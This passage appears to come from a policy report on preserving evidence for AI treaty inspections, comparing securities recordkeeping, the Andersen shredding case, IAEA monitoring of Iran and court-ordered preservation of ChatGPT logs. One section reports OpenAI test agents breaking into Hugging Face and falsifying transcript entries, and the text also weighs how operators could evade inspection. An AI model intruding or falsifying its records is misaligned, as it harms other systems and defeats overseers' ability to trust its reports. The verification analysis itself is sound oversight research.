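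Suppose a trader enters an order at 10:02 for the firm's own account. At 15:40, after the price has risen, the trader changes the entry to make it look as if the order came from a favoured customer. WORM storage would hold both versions, because the second could not overwrite the first. Under the audit-trail option, an examiner who opened the order would see the customer's name, but the trail would also show the original entry, the time of the change and who made it. Neither system would have stopped the trader from entering false information at 10:02, because storage rules only protect a record from later changes.

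The audit trail gives firms more flexibility, but it depends on software that the firm itself runs. An administrator who can edit both the record and the trail could remove the evidence of a change, although cryptographic methods can expose that too. WORM storage is harder to alter through software, but the disk can still be lost or destroyed. Firms using either option must therefore keep a backup system or have another way to reach the records if the main system fails.

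### How the regulator gets the records

Broker-dealers must be ready at all times to hand over their electronic records, and must provide any record "immediately" when the SEC, state securities regulators or the industry's self-regulatory organisations ask for it. The firm must supply the record and its audit trail in a format examiners can use, along with the information they need to locate the record. Without that last requirement, a firm could comply by delivering a mass of unsorted records.

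The SEC also requires someone with access to the system to sign a promise that they will download the records for regulators if the firm does not. The firm files this promise with its examining authority. The signer can be a senior executive or someone unaffiliated with the firm. An executive may name up to two officers and three specialists to help, but remains responsible.

Many firms rent storage from another company. If a firm can reach its records without the storage company's help, the storage company may promise the SEC that it will assist an examination as far as it can and not impede it. Otherwise, the storage company has to promise to let SEC representatives examine the records during business hours and to supply copies promptly.

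An outsider who already has access could be very useful in the notice gap, because they could start copying the records as soon as a request arrived. But brokers may instead choose one of their own executives, who is poor protection if the firm's management has decided to cheat. A treaty could require an outsider, but it would have to be one that the suspected government could not order to refuse, which probably rules out companies based in that country.

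### Arthur Andersen's shredding

In 2001, stockbrokers had to keep their working records, but the accountants who audited public companies had no equally clear duty. Enron, an energy trader audited by Arthur Andersen, had hidden much of its debt in off-the-books partnerships. On October 16 of that year, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and six days later the SEC began to investigate both firms.

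The next day, according to the indictment quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), Andersen's partners began a "wholesale destruction of documents" in Houston. They told staff to work overtime if necessary. The destruction extended to email and hard drives, and to offices in Portland, Chicago and London. It ended on November 9, according to Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory Too Little Too Late*, when the lead partner's secretary sent an email saying "No more shredding". The SEC had served a subpoena the day before.

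Andersen had 17 days between the start of the investigation and the formal demand for documents. It used them to carry out its document retention policy, which called for destroying papers it no longer needed. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Project Corporate Counsel Part II* quotes a partner telling staff that, once the firm had followed the policy, anything of interest to somebody would be "gone and irretrievable".

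Prosecutors had trouble finding a law that covered the shredding. The Senate Judiciary Committee complained that one statute made it a crime to persuade someone else to destroy documents but not to destroy them oneself. Courts had interpreted another statute to cover only destruction closely connected with a judicial proceeding. The government charged Andersen under the first statute, for "corruptly" persuading its employees to shred documents, and a jury convicted the firm in June 2002.

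The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge had misstated the offence to the jury. The two main faults, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, were that the jury could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful", and that it did not have to find any link between the shredding and a particular official proceeding. The Court did not find that Andersen had behaved properly. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen*, thought a properly instructed second jury might well have convicted it again.

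By then, little of Andersen was left to retry. It had lost its clients after the indictment and shrunk from 28,000 American employees to a small staff, as Greenhouse reported in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*. Because the indictment destroyed the firm without a valid conviction, it is hard to use Andersen as evidence of what the law itself deters.

### Destroying records before an investigation begins

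Congress had already closed the gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act added section 1519 to title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, conceal or falsify a record to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according to FindLaw's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*; the Senate committee's bill had proposed ten.

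Destroying a record "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter is enough for the offence. The committee said it meant this wording to allow prosecution even if no proceeding was pending or imminent when the record was destroyed. It also meant the offence to cover informal inquiries and people who destroy the records themselves. Someone who burns papers in March because an investigation might begin in June can be guilty even if the agency has not yet heard of the case.

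Prosecutors still have to prove that the person intended to obstruct. Andersen's officials expected an SEC investigation, so "contemplation" would have been easy to show. They could still have said that they were following the retention policy and did not intend to obstruct anyone. A jury might not have believed them, but the government would have had to prove intent, the same issue that American judges now have to decide under Rule 37(e).

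The committee's bill dealt with this more directly by also requiring accountants to keep their audit papers for five years. Wilfully failing to keep them would be a crime even if nobody had an investigation in mind. The SEC was to extend the duty to other material, including records that cast doubt on the auditor's conclusions. The committee thought that if rules like these had been in place in 2001, "countless documents might have been saved from the shredder".

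That claim is plausible for Andersen, which seems to have cared a good deal about having a policy it could point to. A retention policy that permits destruction gives employees an excuse, and a legal requirement to keep records for at least five years removes it. A firm willing to commit a serious crime might still have shredded the papers, but it would have had to break a definite rule, and investigators could have asked for a specific set of papers and noticed it was missing.

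### Messages that never entered the record

Brokers' employees discussed business by text message or WhatsApp on their own phones, often without any plan to hide a crime. This avoided leaving a record more easily than altering or deleting one. The firm's system captured none of the messages, so neither the unalterable storage nor the audit trail could preserve them.

J.P. Morgan Securities paid the first large penalty, $125 million, in December 2021, according to The DI Wire's *SEC Fines 16 Firms $81 Million Over Off-Channel Communications*. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 firms a total of $1.1 billion. They included Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup's trading arm, according to *SEC Charges 26 Firms for Off-Channel Communications Violations*. Another 16 agreed in February 2024 to pay more than $81 million. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the SEC called the use of off-channel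 communications "pervasive and longstanding" and that the firms admitted it.

Senior executives also used off-channel communications. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crackdown on 'Off-Channel' Communications* (2024) describes settlements with 26 firms in August 2024 and notes that some messaging methods are inherently hard to track. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the SEC fined more than 70 firms a total of over $600 million. By the next round, in January 2025, it had charged more than 100 firms since December 2021, according to BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*.

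In that January round, 12 firms paid more than $63 million. Most penalties were between $4 million and $12 million, but one firm paid only $600,000 because it had reported itself. That discount was far larger than the 50 percent the European Commission gave IFF. A generous discount made sense because, if a message never entered the firm's systems, the regulator may have no way to learn of it unless the firm or someone in the conversation comes forward.

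The campaign stopped soon afterwards. A new administration took office that month, and the SEC's new leadership later disowned the cases. In a statement carried by CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency said the previous Commission had brought 95 actions over these messages since fiscal year 2022, with penalties of $2.3 billion. That averages about $24 million per action. Only $71 million of the total came in fiscal 2025, all of it early in the year, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC FY25 Enforcement Results Reflect Shift in Priorities*.

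The SEC now says these cases identified no direct harm to investors, were based on a misreading of the law and used resources that should have gone to fighting fraud. *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*, from the law firm Patterson Belknap, also quotes the SEC's complaint of "a bias for volume of cases brought versus matters of investor protection". As of July 2026, Rule 17a-4 still required brokers to keep their business messages.

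The complaint about harm has some force. Most of Wall Street's largest firms broke the rule for years, so it was clearly a poor fit with how people talk at work, and fining all of them did not uncover a major fraud. But one would expect to hear the same complaint about any missing record, because investigators find harm by reading messages, and nobody had kept these. Google similarly argued that nobody had shown any relevant chats were missing.

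Trades are probably much harder to keep out of the records than conversations. Each trade has a buyer and a seller, who usually both keep records, and money and securities have to change hands. If one broker leaves out a sale, its records will not match its own holdings or the other broker's records. Leaving out a text message between two colleagues creates no such mismatch, because the message doesn't change any balance.

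For an agreement on AI, a standing record duty would therefore work best for activities that also leave evidence outside the record. A training job on a declared cluster uses chips and electricity that someone else can count, so inspectors could notice if the logs accounted for only half the cluster's time. Engineers' conversations about the purpose of the job would be much easier to keep out of the record. Some AI companies already have to keep certain records under domestic laws, but relying on those laws is risky because a regulator can lose interest in enforcing a duty that is still law, as the SEC did.

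### Iran kept the recordings

The SEC can require a broker to open its records, but the IAEA, the nuclear agency that had inspected Iraq, had no such power over Iran when it agreed in February 2021 to let Iran keep the recordings from the agency's surveillance cameras. Iran was cutting back the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States had abandoned. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept filming at places such as the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions.

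The arrangement made sense as a stopgap. If the two governments had restored the deal within a few months, the Agency could have watched the footage and filled in what it had missed. Until then, it could not see the footage or tell whether it was complete.

The deal was not revived, and in June 2022, after the Agency's board criticised Iran for failing to cooperate, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. This was a much more serious loss than the withheld recordings, which Iran could still hand over at any time. From June 2022 there were periods for which no footage existed.

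The Agency afterwards reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what a state has and where it is. It could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made, or how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It later said it would not be able to restore this knowledge.

A later visit cannot repair such a gap. Suppose a workshop can make up to 50 centrifuges a month and nobody films it for a year. Inspectors return and count 400 new machines. The workshop could have made 600, so as many as 200 might be somewhere else, or they might never have been made because the workshop was short of parts or closed for repairs. The host could show its production logs, but it wrote them when nobody could check them. Even a host that had hidden nothing would have trouble proving it, as Iraq did with the weapons it destroyed in 1991.

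The uncertainty became more important after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had told the Agency that month about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the strikes began. In November 2026 the Agency had still not inspected the plant and was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without a reliable count of centrifuges, it would also have been hard to say how many Iran could have installed there.

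The Agency had not returned to any of the bombed sites and could not verify what had become of Iran's near weapons-grade uranium. In the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, Liechtenstein (2026) quotes the Agency's view that this lack of information needs to be put right "with the utmost urgency". Iran replied that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also worried that others would misuse information about its nuclear programme, after the United States had offered up to $20 million for such information. The Agency said it was ready to resume its work at short notice, but it could not do so while Iran refused to admit its inspectors.

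Iran's recordings could not replace access, because handing them over was a form of access that Iran could refuse. The recordings gave Iran something to bargain with, and it had the most reason to withhold them when they were most useful to the Agency. If the cameras had sent an encrypted copy abroad as they filmed, Iran could not have destroyed the only copy. But if Iran had also held the only key, the Agency still could not have watched the footage.

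## What must AI companies already preserve, and from what moment?

AI companies already have to preserve some records, usually because of a lawsuit, a regulator's order, a serious incident or the release of a product. No AI-specific rule requires preservation once inspectors ask to visit a data center, and few rules cover training. The closest example of a sudden preservation duty at a large AI service is a 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations users had deleted.

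### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using Times articles to build AI models. The newspaper also alleged that ChatGPT gave copies of articles to people who had not paid for them. The best evidence for the second claim would be in ChatGPT's output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered. Other publishers brought similar cases, and court papers call the group the News Plaintiffs.

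OpenAI stored most conversations, partly so that users could return to them, but erased chats within 30 days if users deleted them or marked them as temporary. In January 2025 the News Plaintiffs asked Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, to order OpenAI to keep everything. Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set the deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would.

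On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. OpenAI had to do this even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered most customers of the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The versions for large businesses and universities were exempt. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI never stored their conversations.

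OpenAI (2025) objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people, who used ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and questions about a relative's illness. It also thought the extra data were useless, because it already had so many conversations, tens of billions, that the two sides were going to examine a sample anyway. By OpenAI's calculation, the plaintiffs had implicitly admitted that at least 99.994 percent of the data they wanted preserved were irrelevant to their claims.

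The plaintiffs replied that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the conversation to hide what they did. A sample of the remaining conversations would then understate how often this happened. Suppose 100 of a million conversations reproduce a newspaper article, and users delete 100,000 of the million. If they delete at random, about 90 of the 100 remain among 900,000, and a sample would give the right rate of about 10 in every 100,000. But if they deliberately delete 60 of the 100, only 40 remain, and a sample would give a rate of about 4 in every 100,000.

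OpenAI answered that nobody had produced evidence of users deleting chats to hide infringement. The theory made even less sense for API customers, who could not pick out individual logs for deletion, but Wang kept the API under the order. On June 26 the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to lift it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That claim is weak because it doesn't indicate how many users would do so. Wang had by then ordered a test comparing deleted conversations with the rest, but the public version of a later court filing redacts the results.

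### How well the order worked

OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on September 26, 2025, by agreement between the two sides. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) gives no reason for the agreement. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, most of them news sites. The parties' ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) did not change.

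OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could access the saved data, and that it was not giving the data to anyone at the time. Wang issued the order in mid-May, but the data go back to April, probably because OpenAI took up to 30 days to erase deleted chats and still had some from April.

How fully OpenAI obeyed the order is in dispute. In June 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had immediately taken the steps available to it and was saving the text of ChatGPT and API conversations. Complying with the literal terms of the order would have taken months of engineering. By OpenAI's account, Wang then limited the order to what the company had already done.

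In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI went on deleting conversations after the order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). When the parties later chose a sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI had to replace more than a million of them because it had deleted the originals. The October 2025 agreement mentions data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order, so it evidently saved some data. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In March, Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions while ordering OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

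In the motion, the News Plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of hiding what its systems could do. OpenAI had told the court it had no way to search its logs for the publishers' articles and would have to build one at great cost. The News Plaintiffs say it had such tools all along, and that they learned this only after Wang made an OpenAI witness testify a second time. If they are right, OpenAI could have searched each month's logs, kept only the relevant conversations, and avoided most of the privacy problem. Inspectors at a data center would be in a similar position, because the operator knows much better than they do what its systems can search or save.

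Some logs survived in a form that was hard to use. According to the motion, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of them on at least 24 occasions after the lawsuit began, which made them unsearchable. Before producing the sample of 20 million, it used an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion passages, and Wang called the result unusable. A treaty would therefore have to specify the form in which a state keeps its records, as the SEC does for stockbrokers.

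OpenAI's response to Wang's order suggests that companies would struggle to meet a preservation duty that begins on the day of a request. OpenAI had been in the lawsuit for 17 months and had discussed these logs with its opponents for much of that time, but it still said it needed months to comply in full. An operator that had just learned of a preservation duty would have little chance of complying within two days unless it had already built the means to do so.

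### Logs, documents and incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its record duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft technical standard, notes that financial firms may have to keep logs for longer and that providers must give logs to authorities that make a reasoned request.

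Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after it puts the system on the market. This documentation describes how the system was designed and tested, so it would help an investigator understand the system, but unlike logs, it does not record what the system did on a particular day.

Article 73 comes closest to a freeze. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, the limit is ten days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must inform the competent authorities before making any change to the system during the investigation that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

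This is a weak freeze. The provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system, but the article does not expressly require it to wait for their consent. The provider may also leave the system running. And because the duty begins only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, a company can delay the duty by not looking for incidents.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the changes give businesses more time to comply with the high-risk rules. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into other products.

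Article 73's starting date is less clear. An unofficial online edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, gives it as August 2, 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the whole legal framework for those systems has been postponed. The ban on altering a system therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

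| AI Act duty | What starts it | How long it lasts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Ordinary operation | At least 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep technical documents (Article 18) | Putting the system on the market | 10 years | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Do not alter the system (Article 73) | A serious incident | Until the provider informs the authorities | Formally August 2026, but probably little effect before December 2027 |

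### The Commission's retention orders to X

The European Commission has used powers outside the AI Act to make a company preserve records about an AI model. In January 2026, after users of the social network X had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. An earlier order to X, in January 2025, covered documents about changes to the algorithms that choose which posts users see.

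The Commission issued both orders under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened a formal investigation into Grok on January 26, more than two weeks after the retention order. X therefore had less time to destroy documents lawfully than it would have had under the duty in the IFF case. But the order also gave X warning, and no officials came to seal an office or copy a phone.

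The Commission could use this power because X is a very large online platform. A data center that only trains models is not a platform, so the Commission could not send its operator such an order merely because it suspected a forbidden training run.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's duty to keep records is narrow. A developer that redacts part of a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years.

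A deadline for reporting an incident does not ensure that the evidence is kept. If a company's systems delete logs after 14 days, the company could lawfully report an incident on the fifteenth day, when the logs from the day of the incident are already gone. The AI Act's six-month retention rule would prevent this for high-risk systems in Europe, once it applies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to keep details of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards, with enough information for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

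The Secure AI Act, one of two bills that Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026, would go further. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would require developers of frontier models, which it defines by their dangerous capabilities, to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. Developers would have to provide the weights and the software needed to run the model, or pay at least $100,000 for each day that it stayed available without the agency's guidance. The government could not block the release. Such access is currently voluntary, under an executive order from June 2026.

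The other bill would apply to data centers that can draw at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they are used for AI. Operators would report their electricity and water use every year, and the government would publish the figures. Knowingly failing to report could cost an operator up to $100,000 a day. These reports might help other countries find large data centers, but an annual electricity total would not show whether or when a training run took place.

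Neither bill is law. With only a few months left in the session, King & Spalding thought Congress was unlikely to pass them in their current form. Even if it did, developers would have to provide weights only for models they planned to release, so a developer that trained a model and used it only internally could avoid the duty.

### What OpenAI could show outside investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI voluntarily invited three researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what the researchers did and did not receive during six days on OpenAI's premises.

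OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and let them question nine of its researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for a more complete set and got it on their third visit, more than two weeks after the first.

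Most transcripts were still missing a small part, often because the computing environment had restarted, and some ended early. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. The investigators worked out approximate times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board between July 7 and July 13. Later events were outside the agreed scope.

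The investigators also could not be sure that the records were genuine. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case they found was small and obvious. OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, a week after the period under investigation. According to OpenAI, agents had gained enough access to its systems by July 19 that they could probably have changed the messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had, but could not rule it out.

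The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been sensible for security, and it presumably preserved the weights, but it prevented anyone outside the company from testing how the model behaved in a similar situation. A treaty that required a state to freeze a model in this way would also need to specify who could unfreeze it for testing.

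OpenAI answered questions and supplied extra data on request, so its records, even with these gaps, are probably close to the best an unprepared company can provide. Gaps in a suspected state's logs could be just as innocent. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, which would make an unexplained gap more suspicious.

### Training runs and inspection requests

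Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to keep technical documentation on each model. The documentation must describe the training process and state how much computation it used. Anyone enforcing a treaty that limits training would need that figure.

But the company writes this documentation itself, and the Act does not require it to keep the machine logs that would let someone check the figure. The duty also applies only to models the company offers in the EU, and a government that trained a forbidden model in secret would have no reason to offer it there.

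Legal duties in lawsuits can also cover training. OpenAI had to let the News Plaintiffs inspect its training data on special computers in a guarded room, and authors suing the company plan a separate motion over its alleged destruction of data about books. But these duties cover only what is relevant to the dispute. Plaintiffs in a copyright case need to show which articles went into a model, and they can usually do so without checkpoints or a record of which chips were running.

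The competition rules in the IFF case would bind an AI company, like any other company, from the moment it received an inspection decision. It would have to keep records about the suspected cartel or abuse of market power. A government that agreed to inspections of its data centers could not rely on any of these laws to preserve evidence of a training run. It would have to create a duty to preserve that evidence in the treaty and in its own law.

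## What would a freeze at an AI data center have to capture?

A freeze at an AI data center would have to preserve enough evidence to show which chips were there, what they ran, how much computation they did and which models resulted. Most of this evidence costs little to store. But ordinary work destroys some of it within seconds or hours, so the operator's own staff would have to start saving it long before the inspectors arrived.

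### The evidence for each question

The chips are the easiest to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The count could begin before the inspectors arrive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video walkthroughs that an auditor directs remotely. An auditor could start one within an hour or so of the request.

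To find out what the chips ran, inspectors would need the code, the training data and the records of the job scheduler, which assigns work to chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes logging and reviewing training data, for example to check whether a developer used AI-generated text that an agreement restricts.

Network traffic can be used to check the scheduler's records. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. According to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), each healthy chip in such a group either sends data at full speed or waits, and network switches can measure this microsecond by microsecond. This pattern would suggest that thousands of chips were working on one job, however the job was labeled in the scheduler's records. But Nvidia's engineers use these measurements to find slow machines, and the method might not work against an operator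 trying to disguise a job.

The amount of computation depends on how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors verify the register and then check whether the unverified chip time would be enough for a violation. Over 30 days, 40,000 chips provide 28.8 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 27 million, the remaining 1.8 million would be enough to run the whole site for 45 hours. Power readings could help show whether chips were idle during the unverified hours, although Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power use alone what kind of work a chip was doing.

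Weights and checkpoints are the best evidence of which models a training run produced. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) mentions methods for testing whether one model derives from another. If a model turned up elsewhere a year later, a preserved checkpoint might connect it to the suspected training run.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it normally lasts | Does an outside party have a copy? |
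|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Operator | Seconds or less during work | No |
| Network traffic | Operator | Microseconds; summaries may last weeks | Rarely |
| Checkpoints | Developer, often on the operator's storage | 15 minutes to several months | Rarely |
| Finished weights | Developer | Often years | Only if the developer shares them |
| Code and training data | Developer | Often years | Sometimes, if the data are public |
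| Job scheduler records | Operator | Weeks or months | Sometimes a software supplier |
| Power use | Operator and electricity company | Often years for bills, less for detailed readings | Yes, but usually only the site's total |
| Access and maintenance records | Operator, security firms and equipment suppliers | Months or years | Sometimes a supplier's repair records |

The longer periods in the table are rough, because they depend on each company's policy. The suspected government could probably also give orders to the local electricity company.

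Foreign suppliers may be more useful. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia accelerators that five organisations ran together. SK Telecom operated the cloud, Upstage developed the model, and Lablup, Nvidia and VAST Data provided the scheduling software, chips and storage. Each organisation collected its own measurements, and the five then pooled them. At a site like this, a foreign supplier might have measurements that the host government could not delete.

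### What two days allow

Suppose the suspected site has 40,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the number Nvidia gives for a 100-megawatt data center. Their memory totals 12 petabytes, or 12,000 terabytes. A site with 100,000 older chips, each with 80 gigabytes, would have only 8 petabytes.

The site is training a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint holds the weights, a more precise copy of them, and the running averages the training program uses to adjust them. At 14 bytes per parameter, the full checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes.

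How fast the operator could copy these data depends on the connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats 100 gigabits per second as typical for a link at a data center's edge. Inside the data center, the adapters that connect machines run at 1,600 gigabits per second for Rubin systems, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*.

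| Data | Size | Copying time over one outside link | Copying time over one internal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 160 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Checkpoint | 14 terabytes | 19 minutes | 70 seconds |
| All accelerator memory | 12 petabytes | 11 days | 17 hours |

Over a single outside link, the operator could copy the weights more than a thousand times if inspectors took two days to arrive, and 22 times if they took an hour. Inspectors would have to arrive within three minutes to prevent the first copy. Slow storage could make copying take longer, but a large site can also use many connections at once. A treaty therefore has to assume that a dishonest operator has already copied the weights.

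The accelerator memory is too large to send abroad over one link before the inspectors arrive, so any saved copy would probably have to stay in the building, under the operator's control.

The site could also do a lot of training in two days. Nvidia rates it at 700 exaflops for training with 8-bit numbers, or 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A training run at 40 percent of that speed would perform about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations in two days. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a run that was a little over halfway there when the inspection was requested could cross it before the inspectors arrived.

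### What to save first

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) gives an average of 20 seconds per step for training at Meta. Each step overwrites much of the accelerators' memory. The system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

Operators may not keep those checkpoints for long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises engineers to save one every five to ten minutes, keep the last three and delete older ones automatically. An operator that followed this advice would delete every checkpoint it had at the time of the request within the next 15 to 30 minutes. If it saved as often as Meta but kept only three, it would delete them within 100 minutes. The operators of the 504-chip cluster seem to have kept many more, since their stored data grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from checkpoints.

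Turning off the automatic deletion would cost little. At Meta's pace, the example site would save 86 checkpoints in two days, a total of about 1.2 petabytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* prices a 28-terabyte hard disk at €500, so enough disks to hold the checkpoints would cost about €22,000, though faster storage would cost more.

Investigators of computer crime usually collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems, starting with accelerator memory, followed by the text given to the model, data moving across the network and the servers' main memory. Logs, databases the model consulted and records of AI agents' actions come next. Checkpoints and weights are eighth, and training data and its history are last.

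One proposed order for preserving evidence ranks it by how quickly it disappears on its own, and treats model weights as fairly stable. At a suspected data center, weights should move up the list, because an operator that is cheating has a reason to delete them.

Accelerator memory should move down because it is hard to collect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call its recovery "largely aspirational" with current tools, and say it usually requires instruments installed before the incident. Even a successful copy may be unreliable. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) warns that software alone cannot guarantee a trustworthy copy of a computer's memory, because an attacker who controls the machine can supply false data. For an honest training job, a new checkpoint would capture most of what matters anyway.

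A workable order for the operator's staff might be:

1. Turn off automatic deletion and withdraw everyone's permission to delete files.
2. Copy the list of running jobs and any short-lived diagnostic data.
3. Save a checkpoint of every training job.
4. Copy the scheduler, network and power logs to storage that the operator does not control alone.
5. Record fingerprints of the finished weights, code and training data, and leave the originals in place.
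6. Secure the access, purchase and maintenance records.

The second step could preserve useful evidence of which chips were working together. Meta's engineers collect data on how their GPUs communicate so that they can find the machine responsible when a job hangs. These data typically take up less than a megabyte per GPU, or less than 40 gigabytes for 40,000 chips, and stay in the servers' main memory only temporarily.

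The operator could also send the inspecting state a fingerprint of each new checkpoint, so that the operator could not substitute an altered checkpoint later. One programmable chip of the kind that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes could process 14 terabytes in about four and a half minutes.

Staff could complete the first three steps within an hour only if they had prepared for them, as the commander of a START I missile base could. OpenAI said it needed months to comply fully with an order to preserve its chat logs.

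### Stop all work

The strictest freeze would halt every job until the inspectors arrived. Only this design would prevent the declared chips from finishing a forbidden model in the meantime. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes such a pause as an emergency measure for extreme cases and warns of its high economic cost.

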